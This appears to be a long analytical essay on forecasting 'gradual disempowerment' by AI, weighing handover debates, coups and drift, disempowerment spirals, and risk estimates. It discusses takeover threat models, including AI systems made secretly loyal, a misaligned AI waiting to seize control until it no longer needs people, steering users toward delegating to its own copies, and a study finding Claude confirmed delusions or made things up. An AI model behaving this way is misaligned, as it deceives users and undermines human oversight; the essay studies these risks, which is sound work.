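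The same commenter suggested that persuasion also played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and aristocrats who read them sometimes sincerely came to believe that the people should have more power. AI systems that produce most of our culture might persuade leaders similarly. However, the French court put up with Voltaire's hostility partly because nobody on its side was as funny, and AI could help every side write wittily. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their material might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose it if they preferred its message.

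Kulveit is less confident that people would choose well. He thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. As an example, he says that anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems that make culture. But another participant noted that those humans may be shareholders in companies that compete for attention, and such companies would promote whatever gets the most clicks. Ideas could spread this way even if nobody wanted them, and some might persuade powerful people to give up control.

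### Leaders who choose to give up power

Davidson's argument assumes that powerful people want to stay powerful. Krueger thinks some would accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI takes full control. Those who refuse might eventually be forced to accept, because each person who accepts gains an advantage now, and the others have to match it or lose their position before the hundred years are up. Leaders could agree to refuse together, but they would then have to divide the benefits of cooperating, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

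Davidson replied that this story depends on AI being misaligned, because otherwise the leaders could hand over power to systems that represented their interests. Krueger disagreed. People already sacrifice their long-term interests for short-term ones, and he fears that some would knowingly build AI that seeks power, even if they could build AI that doesn't.

The bargain is hard to classify. If an AI system demands future control in return for its help, it is seeking power, and a broad estimate of the risk of AI takeover may already include this case. If the owner designs the system to inherit everything because that somehow makes it more competitive today, the system is following the owner's plan. In that case, no human ends up in charge, even though no AI disobeyed its owner. Krueger doesn't explain why an obedient system that left its owner in charge would be less competitive, except by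 appealing to the heavy burden of alignment. If that burden turned out to be light, few leaders would need to make the bargain.

Davidson considered a similar trade, in which a group raises its status by 5% over the next 20 years but adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster afterwards. He thinks most people would refuse, because they would expect long, very comfortable lives and would have a lot to lose.

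Other people might give up control because they think it is right, as in successionism, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an essay that portrays people as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Teslo doesn't think the view is common. One reader of Millidge's essay defended a milder version, in which sophisticated AI agents deserve control of the future as our children do. The reader added that aristocrats weren't a single class with a common interest in stopping the Industrial Revolution, and many benefited from it. Another reader asked whether the new rulers would care about humans in return, especially if humans didn't seem to care about themselves.

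Successionism could affect everyone else even if only the people at the top believed in it. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes thought that rich owners or governments might come to prefer some replacement for humanity, such as a simulation of its greatest moments, to feeding humans as they are. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be very cheap by then. That makes survival more likely, but it would still depend on the owners' goodwill.

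Teslo distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", in which people survive but AI decides where civilisation goes. Its supporters include the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power by accident, but he is open to everyone giving it up deliberately. He warns in his notes that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

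A handover like that might not be gradual, and its supporters wouldn't call it a catastrophe. But someone who thinks humanity loses most of its potential when it stops choosing its own goals would have to call it one, even if everyone had agreed to it.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some of the people Davidson expects to hold on to power argued about this publicly in November 2026. On 25 November, the news site Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, told Mills that some employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that people will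 want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

Other leaders rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. Castro reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but sees large benefits in letting it complete some tasks from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing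 anything different in their products. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

Commentators disagreed about Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders made it reasonable to infer support for a handover. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

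The public statements fit Davidson's expectation, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all said that people should stay in charge. But leaders can give up power without wanting to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard in October that there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball urged the audience to reject this consensus and said that people share it because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Someone who believes that a handover will happen anyway has little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better idea of what to do with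 superintelligent AI.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for cars and cancer drugs, but less clear for drafting laws, assessing taxes or advising ministers, tasks that make up much of the work of government. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people hand over these tasks one at a time and never have to decide that AI should govern.

### Coups and drift

If Davidson is right and some people do stay in charge, it still matters how they came to hold power. A small group could seize it deliberately, which is the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report Davidson co-wrote. Or the group could end up with power because everyone else had lost theirs.

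80,000 Hours describes several ways to carry out a deliberate power grab. Developers could train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to one person or a small group while they seemed to work normally, and later systems might share that loyalty. A country with a large lead in hacking could take over another's automated forces. Small forces have sometimes managed coups without any technological advantage, by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

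Through drift, owners and officials can follow ordinary incentives and everyone else loses influence as a result. Davidson connects this to the "intelligence curse", an idea named after the resource curse that can afflict oil-rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* set it out in 2025. It applies Kulveit and colleagues' worry about a state that lives on AI profits to companies as well. Davidson says that this is not just "another version of powergrabs". The outcome is similar, but the mechanism is very different because nobody has to seek power illegitimately.

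A deliberate power grab and a gradual drift can also mix. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex AI whose executives sit on a government council. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and all its systems run on Apex's technology. By 2035, the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because thousands of small recommendations from their AI systems already push each big decision their way. The systems are secretly furthering Apex's interests, so the executives do more than drift into power, even though they never stage a coup.

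A forecaster therefore has to ask both how people lose power and who has it afterwards. The answers determine which of the older risks, if any, already included a given future:

| How people lose power | Who is in charge at the end | Where an older estimate might have counted it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses AI to stage a coup | The group | Power concentration |
| Income and influence drift to owners and officials | The owners and officials | Power concentration, if it covered more than coups |
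| Leaders become figureheads for obedient AI | No human | "Other catastrophe", or nowhere |
| Leaders accept power now in return for AI control later | No human | AI takeover, if the AI sought the bargain |
| People willingly hand over to AI they trust | No human | Perhaps under "no catastrophe" |

Drift is the hardest of these to classify, because "power concentration" can mean either an outcome or a way of reaching it. Suppose someone put the chance of power concentration at 5% before reading about gradual disempowerment. If they meant the chance that a small group would end up with nearly all power by any route, that estimate already included drift in principle. They might still raise it if they had never considered how drift could happen.

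Someone who put the risk of power concentration at 5% may have been estimating only the chance of a coup. If so, and they now see a 4% chance that power drifts to a small group without a coup, their estimate should rise to 9%. The reasons behind the 5% usually show what it covered. Someone who thought about armies and secret loyalties was probably estimating coups, while someone who thought about wages and tax revenue was probably allowing for drift.

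Those reasons are mostly unavailable for older estimates by specialists. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, for example, the only category that covered drift towards a small elite was "other scenarios".

Even an estimate that covered drift may have assumed that too small a group would end up in power. Davidson expects coups to concentrate power more than drift does. A coup might leave a dictator and a few allies in charge, while drift might leave a whole class of investors, executives and officials. Even if that class numbered in the millions, billions of other people would have lost their say. A forecaster who pictured power concentration as a dictatorship would not have counted this outcome, even though humans would still be running the world.

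## Does it make AI takeover and power grabs more likely?

If dependence on AI makes takeovers or power grabs easier, a forecaster who accepts all of Davidson's objections and doesn't list gradual disempowerment as a separate risk still has a reason to raise their estimate of total risk. The increase would come from higher estimates for AI takeover and power grabs.

Kulveit and colleagues contrasted gradual disempowerment with an abrupt takeover, but one co-author later connected the two. A critic expected the process to end in power concentration or ordinary misalignment, and the co-author replied online that gradual disempowerment increases the risk of takeover much as a race between AI developers does, but more generally. Competition could push banks, ministries and armies to rely on AI before anyone has good evidence that it is safe, just as a race pushes developers to cut back on testing.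 The co-author conceded that the paper hardly develops this connection and that the other authors might not agree.

The same co-author thinks people could lose most of their influence without any takeover, so gradual disempowerment would be a danger in itself as well as a cause of takeover. Davidson doubts that it is a separate danger but partly accepts that it makes takeover more likely. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects people's wealth and formal authority to keep AI working in their interests, but grants that both would protect them much less if AI were misaligned. After an exchange with Krueger, he suggested that the argument is better understood as "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI". Such pressure would make a takeover more likely, but Davidson doesn't say whether people who had overlooked it should raise their estimates of that risk.

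### Losing the ability to respond

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a pattern that could explain why dependence would make a takeover easier. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens its victim's ability to respond to it, so the threat grows and weakens the victim further. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each success makes the next one easier.

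Responding to a threat requires noticing it, working out what to do, carrying out the plan, and getting people to cooperate. Heavy reliance on AI could interfere with each of these steps. Officials who get their information from AI systems might not find out that the systems are misbehaving. If nobody remembers how to run the power grid without software, switching the software off would itself be a disaster. People also might not want to respond. Krueger told Davidson that he worried most about a culture in which the winning idea is to hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

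Dependence also gives a misaligned system more opportunities. Duvenaud, discussing tests for sabotage by AI systems, pointed out that the decisive steps in a takeover might look innocent at the time. A system could get its users into the habit of letting it delegate work to copies of itself, instead of writing a script and offering to have a trusted model check it, or it could propose a chain of command that is hard to audit later. An organisation that runs on AI will receive such proposals far more often than one that uses AI for a few tasks.

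The damage from a spiral usually spreads beyond the original threat. HIV destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections a healthy body would survive. Similarly, a society that has spent years replacing people with AI might succumb to an AI system that today's institutions could contain. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt add that the point of no return typically comes well before the victim is at its weakest.

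This weakens one of Davidson's reasons for leaving gradual disempowerment until later. He argues that people will understand it much better once it begins and can respond then, with powerful AI to help them, whereas a coup or a takeover may leave no time to react. But if gradual disempowerment makes a coup or takeover easier, one could remove people's ability to respond while they are still studying the problem.

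Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risks involve a spiral, though they say they have no tight argument for this. They reason that humanity now has a fair amount of control over its surroundings and few people want a catastrophe, so people would have to lose some of that control before one happened. This shows that a loss of control is likely to come before a catastrophe, but not how often such a loss leads to one. Threats can also strengthen the response to them, as when a bank failure leads to stricter rules for banks. *Disempowerment spirals* doesn't estimate how often threats lead to collapse rather than recovery, which a forecaster would need to know.

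### Rulers who don't need people

Dependence on AI could also make a takeover worse for people, even if it didn't make one more likely. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, explaining why Western states have treated their citizens well.

A commenter on Davidson's notes applied this to misaligned AI, arguing that even fairly serious misalignment might not end in catastrophe if people remained economically indispensable. Another participant agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. People regularly survive under powerful, misaligned governments, but only while those governments need them. A misaligned AI system would likewise have to keep human miners and engineers alive until it had automated mines and factories.

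The historical pattern has exceptions. The Khmer Rouge needed Cambodians to grow rice, yet killed or starved roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population in under four years. The protection may also be weak against an AI system that plans ahead, since it could wait to seize control until it no longer needed anyone. But the system would first need an automated economy, and in the gradual disempowerment scenario people build one.

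### Easier coups, or fewer of them

Besides removing soldiers who might refuse orders, dependence on AI could make a government easier to capture from inside. In Duvenaud's example, officials deploy a slightly superhuman AI system and argue over whether it should care about world peace or put their own country first. The system ends up with muddled instructions, which rival factions compete to edit. Eventually it concentrates on growing one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. In an ordinary government, a faction would have to win over or replace thousands of officials to do this, but with such a system it might only have to change the instructions.

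There would also be more to gain from taking over the state. Duvenaud expects that if people's only income is something like a universal basic income, many will become more or less full-time activists, because persuading the government to give them more would be their main way to get ahead.

On the other hand, people who are gaining power anyway have less reason to risk a coup. If drift towards rule by a few replaces some coups, the total risk of power concentration might hardly change. Misaligned AI systems might also have little to gain from a revolt if people were already handing them control. Duvenaud acknowledges that he and his co-authors might have included power grabs in their paper, but he thinks that the slower things change, the harder it is to distinguish grabbing power from growing to keep up with competitors. He asks, for example, whether starting a company or a political party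 counts as a power grab.

Dependence probably still increases the risk of both AI takeover and power grabs, because a weaker motive to seize power protects people less than the ability to resist does. But we can't determine from these arguments how large the increase is.

### How much the total should rise

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of AI takeover at 0.20 if the world comes to depend deeply on AI, and at 0.08 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives deep dependence a probability of 0.6, so the overall chance of takeover is

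0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.152

The forecaster then reads about the competitive pressure to replace people and raises the probability of deep dependence to 0.8. The chance of takeover becomes

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.176

The total risk has risen by 0.024 without any new category of risk. This is the 0.2 increase in the probability of dependence multiplied by the 0.12 that dependence adds to the risk. If dependence did not affect the risk, making it more likely would not change the total.

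Another forecaster might have expected dependence all along but overlooked how badly it would damage people's ability to respond. This forecaster should change the 0.20, perhaps to 0.25. The table shows the overall chance of takeover after either change or both:

| Probability of deep dependence | Takeover risk of 0.20 in a dependent world | Takeover risk of 0.25 in a dependent world |
|---|---|---|
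| 0.6 | 0.152 | 0.182 |
| 0.8 | 0.176 | 0.216 |

These increases apply only to estimates that didn't already account for dependence on AI. For example, someone who based their estimate of takeover risk on the second half of Christiano's 2019 story already assumed deep dependence, so learning that dependence is likely gives them no reason to raise that estimate.

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% already accounts for part of the gradual disempowerment argument, but perhaps not all of it. One of his six steps is an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build highly capable AI systems, which mostly covers the argument that companies will find such systems hard to resist. Another step is a 40% chance that harmful power-seeking, if it occurs, grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, which depends on how well people can fight back. Someone who used his figures and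 later became convinced that people would be less able to fight back than they had assumed might raise the 40% to 50%, which would increase the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. But this is justified only if they had been picturing a society that still ran mostly on human work, with a few dangerous systems in it. If they had already pictured AI running the economy, the 40% should stay the same.

There is also a problem with the jump from 0.152 to 0.176. It assumes that takeover remains equally likely in a dependent world even as the forecaster comes to expect dependence in more circumstances. Perhaps the forecaster had expected deep dependence only if AI became extraordinarily capable, and much of the 0.20 came from the capability. If the new argument is that people will hand their work even to fairly mediocre AI, the extra dependent futures contain systems that are worse at taking over. With a takeover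 risk of 0.12 in those futures, the total is

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.160

The increase is now 0.008, a third of what it was.

### Risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe but need not be one itself. For example, a war between great powers might leave most of humanity alive, but it could push governments to develop more dangerous weapons and stop them from cooperating against other threats. The idea comes from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer and heart disease.

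Ord measures what a factor contributes by how much the total risk would fall without it. In the example above, ruling out deep dependence would reduce the chance of takeover from 0.176 to 0.08, so dependence contributes 0.096. This holds only if dependence causes the difference. If highly capable AI causes both dependence and takeovers, keeping people in their jobs would reduce the risk by less than 0.096, though a forecaster could still treat dependence as a warning sign.

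The contributions of several risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose one kind of takeover happens only if developers are racing and society is also deeply dependent on AI. Preventing either condition would prevent the takeover, so each factor's contribution is the full probability of that takeover. Adding the two contributions would give twice the actual risk.

### Counting a cause and its outcome

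Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with gradual disempowerment. Suppose the forecaster who has raised takeover to 0.176 adds a separate entry of 0.05 for gradual disempowerment, meaning every future in which step-by-step replacement leads people to lose their influence for good. Of that 0.05, 0.03 is for futures in which a misaligned system seizes control at the end, and 0.02 is for futures in which no human is left in charge but no AI system has seized control. Leaving power concentration aside, the two entries add up to 0.226, but the 0.176 already includes the 0.03, so the correct total is 0.196.

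Doctors face the same choice when someone weakened by HIV dies of pneumonia. They can record the death under HIV or pneumonia, but if they count it under both, they count one death twice. The forecaster can likewise sort futures by how they end, with a probability of 0.176 for takeover and 0.02 for gradual disempowerment without takeover. Sorting them by how they begin instead gives 0.05 for gradual disempowerment and 0.146 for takeovers that happen in other ways. The total is 0.196 with either method.

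A forecaster who calls gradual disempowerment "only a risk factor" makes the opposite mistake, counting the 0.176 but leaving out the 0.02. A process that makes takeovers more likely can also leave every human without power even if no takeover happens.

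## How large is the part that neither older route covers?

The 0.02 in that example is an illustrative value for the residual case, in which all humans lose power although no AI system has taken over and no small group of people is left in charge. Published figures imply anything from about 2% to 50%, but most of them also measure other risks.

### Figures that combine the risks

Surveys usually ask about extinction and disempowerment together and leave the cause open. In 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question before the event began,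 but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Specialists in existential risk fall in between. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and they didn't all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though not necessarily a bad one. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

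In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, gave a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That figure is a total that includes AI takeover, so we can't tell from it how much of the risk he attributes to gradual disempowerment.

A few people have split their total risk estimates by cause. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8% that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which would include engineered diseases and dictatorships. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper gave about 40% to "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy", and 20% to scheming AI that takes over directly, or 10% if developers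 take precautions. This commenter worries more about slow failures than about takeover. But the 40% also covers cases where a few people hold power, so the chance of the residual case, in which no human ends up in charge, could be 1% or 39%.

Others don't give a number. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses permanent disempowerment step by step but doesn't estimate its probability.

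### Critch's additional 50%

Andrew Critch made the clearest attempt to add a separate figure in October 2024, a few months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. He estimated an 85% chance that AI leads to human extinction by about 2050, and split that estimate into two parts.

The first part is a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that kills everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. The second part is an "additional" 50% chance of a slower process that Critch calls industrial dehumanization, which resembles his production web. In this process, people keep control of the first AGI systems but then automate one industry after another, and pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination kills everyone. Critch expected this process to become irreversible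 most probably in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

A reader asked whether the two parts described separate futures, and Critch answered with rules for sorting them:

- If a loss of control leads to extinction, it belongs in the 35%.
- If there is no loss of control but industrial dehumanization still kills everyone, it belongs in the 50%.
- If a loss of control leads to extinction by way of industrial dehumanization, it belongs in the 35%, because people can no longer prevent the outcome once they have lost control.

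These rules avoid counting any future twice, so Critch can add the two figures. They also show how pessimistic the second one is. The 50% has to come out of the 65% of futures in which AI doesn't kill everyone through a loss of control. In those futures, the chance of extinction by industrial dehumanization is

0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 77%

Critch has corrected the post at least once. He put 80% of the slower risk between 2030 and 2040. This was 44 percentage points in a version quoted in the comments and is now 40, which is 80% of 50. The 35%, 50% and 85% figures are the same in both versions.

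Even so, the 50% isn't an estimate of the residual case. It is too narrow because it covers only extinction and leaves out every future in which people survive without any influence. It may also be too broad, because Critch thinks the process will depend on successionists. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until they die too. Someone could reasonably count most of that story as power concentration, and others might count a final war as a war risk.

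The evidence for the 50% figure is also thin. Critch bases his expectation partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He concludes from them that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that so small a minority could steer the whole economy toward extinction against everyone else's wishes.

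The reader who asked about overlap also objected that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably give someone a quicker way to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within ten years, but most of the deaths in his slower scenario come later. Another reader gave lower probabilities than Critch but agreed with him about the relative size of the risks, seeing no strong reason to think that an early loss of control accounts for more of the risk than a slow decline among many competing actors.

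### Davidson's factor of ten

Davidson's guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to estimating the risk that neither older route covers. He thinks that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as the older risks, extreme power concentration and catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. If a forecaster gives those older risks a combined probability of 0.20, this adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.22.

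He doesn't make clear whether he is comparing the scenario with both older risks together or with each separately. If each has a probability of 0.10, the second reading adds only 0.01, which is small next to the uncertainty of such a rough guess.

The words "despite solved alignment" matter more, because Davidson's comparison groups any catastrophe caused by AI that is misaligned but doesn't seek power with the older risks. A forecaster whose figure for AI takeover covers only power-seeking systems has to add those catastrophes separately. If their probability is 0.03, the residual case is 0.05 rather than 0.02, even if Davidson's ratio is correct.

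| Estimate | What it measures | Why it isn't the residual case |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023: median 5% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment through AI | Includes takeover and misuse |
| Attendees of the 2026 meeting: median 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Includes takeover and causes other than AI |
| Duvenaud, 2025: 70–80% | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | Includes all routes |
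| Commenter on the paper: about 40% | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy | Includes rule by a few people |
| Critch, 2024: 50% | Extinction without a loss of control | Leaves out powerless survivors, may include wars and rule by successionists |
| Davidson, 2025: a tenth of the older risks | All humans losing power despite solved alignment | Leaves out misaligned AI that doesn't seek power |

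Krueger complained that Davidson set too high a bar by asking whether the scenario was as likely as takeover or a coup. He thought the question should be whether it is likely enough to be worth considering. Davidson accepted the point and edited his post. A 2% risk that humanity permanently loses control of its future would be enormous by most standards, even if it hardly changes a total risk of 20%.

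### Where the disagreement lies

Critch and Davidson start from different estimates of the older risks, so a fairer comparison is what each expects if the older risks don't happen. On Davidson's ratio, the residual case gets 0.02 of the remaining 0.80, or 2.5%. Critch's figure is 77%. If the forecaster adopted that instead, the addition would be 0.80 × 0.77, or about 0.62, and the total would rise from 0.20 to 0.82. This overstates the contrast somewhat, since Critch excludes only a loss of control and not power concentration, but the gap is still very large.

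They don't seem to disagree much about how far automation will go. Davidson expects people to end up doing almost none of the work or decision-making. Suppose that, without a takeover or rule by a few, there is a 0.8 chance that people hand over nearly everything. The residual case then has a probability of

0.80 × 0.8 × (chance that everyone then loses control for good)

The last factor has to be about 3% to get Davidson's 0.02 and about 96% to get 0.62. So most of the gap comes from what happens after people have handed over the work, especially whether they would notice they were losing control and take it back.

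### Would people notice in time?

Davidson thinks they probably would, because a slow process gives them time to study it and respond with the help of powerful AI. He adds that everyone would also have an extremely strong reason to stop it if it threatened to leave them unable to secure basic needs.

One of Critch's readers similarly argued that preventing human extinction would have plenty of support, because people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. It would be harder to agree that humanity was heading for extinction and to agree on which policies would help. AI could help people reach both agreements faster, and if the decline took many years, there would be time to use it.

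These arguments are a good reason to doubt Critch's 50% estimate, which requires people to let a visible process kill them. They apply less well to relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable. Davidson suggested as much when Duvenaud reminded him how often leaders ignore good advice. He thought AI advisers were more likely to warn people about a future in which everybody dies than about one that is much worse than it could have been.

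The case against Davidson depends on the order of events. In the sequence 80,000 Hours describes, clear signs that AI systems are drifting away from people's interests may appear only after officials no longer understand the systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do. By then, people would be least able to act on those signs.

Suppose gradual disempowerment takes 20 years, and each year people have a 10% chance of recognising the problem and reversing it. The chance that they fail every year is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If that 10% chance instead shrinks by a fifth each year as people lose skills and bargaining power, the probability of failure rises to about 60%. If better evidence and better AI advice made their chance grow every year, failure would be very unlikely. A slow process therefore helps people only if they learn at least as fast as they lose the ability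 to respond.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to judge which is happening. They define disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. Handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself make disempowerment permanent, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A government could test some of this, for instance by switching a tax authority to a different AI supplier and checking whether the service still works. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a disaster may be the same ones people need to recover from it. In gradual disempowerment, AI is taking over those institutions.

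### Noticing without objecting

People might also see the change clearly and not mind. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagines that the resources needed to keep one person alive could instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally better. Looking after "legacy" humans might then start to seem irresponsible. In Davidson's own attempt to make the scenario convincing, people take warnings about the loss of control as attacks on their status, and even rigorous studies showing that their AI systems mislead them make little difference.

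Davidson doubts that attitudes would shift this far if older generations no longer died off. One of the paper's co-authors replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, once they stop working and become isolated from the people who shape culture. The co-author expects the same to happen to almost all humans. Cultures also change through mass immigration, and spending more time with AI systems could have a similar effect.

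Krueger thinks the race between AI developers is already an example of people noticing a problem and failing to stop it. The race does show that awareness isn't enough, but each developer can hope to win it, whereas nobody wins if every human ends up powerless. Davidson is therefore still puzzled about why people could never coordinate to take back control from AI systems that weren't trying to keep it.

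### Evidence from conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on whether individuals notice that they are giving up control. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. The four analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that let them study patterns without reading the chats.

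The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", in which someone comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. A person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each. An AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

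Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

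Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second group included people who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

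Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, a change in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

The ratings are more direct evidence of whether people notice. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with the potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had visibly adopted a false belief, but much less often when they had acted against their values. People seem able to recognise a mistake when they face its consequences, such as a partner reacting badly to a message, but they are much less likely to recognise a false belief, because it seems true to them. This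 somewhat supports the worry that a market guided by customer satisfaction won't correct the problem by itself.

The study provides much less evidence about whole societies. Each measurement covers a single conversation, so it can't show whether someone became more dependent over months, let alone whether a company or ministry could still manage without its AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between individual conversations and society. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could increasingly depart from what people want. The study doesn't test either condition.

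A low rate of harm in conversations would not make gradual disempowerment unlikely, either. A company could replace all its staff with AI that never flatters or deceives anyone, and the staff would still lose their wages and bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Someone who gave the residual case a probability of 2% before reading the study has little reason to change that estimate afterwards.

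### Would people fight back?

Noticing a loss of influence would matter more if people acted together. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenarios, each loss of influence leads to the next and society does not resist. He thinks this makes the scenarios less plausible, because new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI in their work. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

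Resistance can also begin before the harm does. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. With AI, expectations could instead prevent the harm. If enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may force governments to restrict it. Jedlička calls a break of this kind a "social singularity".

Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Countries could therefore take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that becomes global. This is a useful correction to forecasts that simply extend current trends, but Jedlička doesn't show that a country that holds back could survive alongside those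 that don't.

Jedlička's historical examples also weaken his case. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and hanged some of them, and the looms stayed in use. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived effects, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention revolution and assume that automated security forces would prevent it. His examples come from times when rulers still needed workers and soldiers, so we can't tell from them whether resistance would work once rulers no longer need either.

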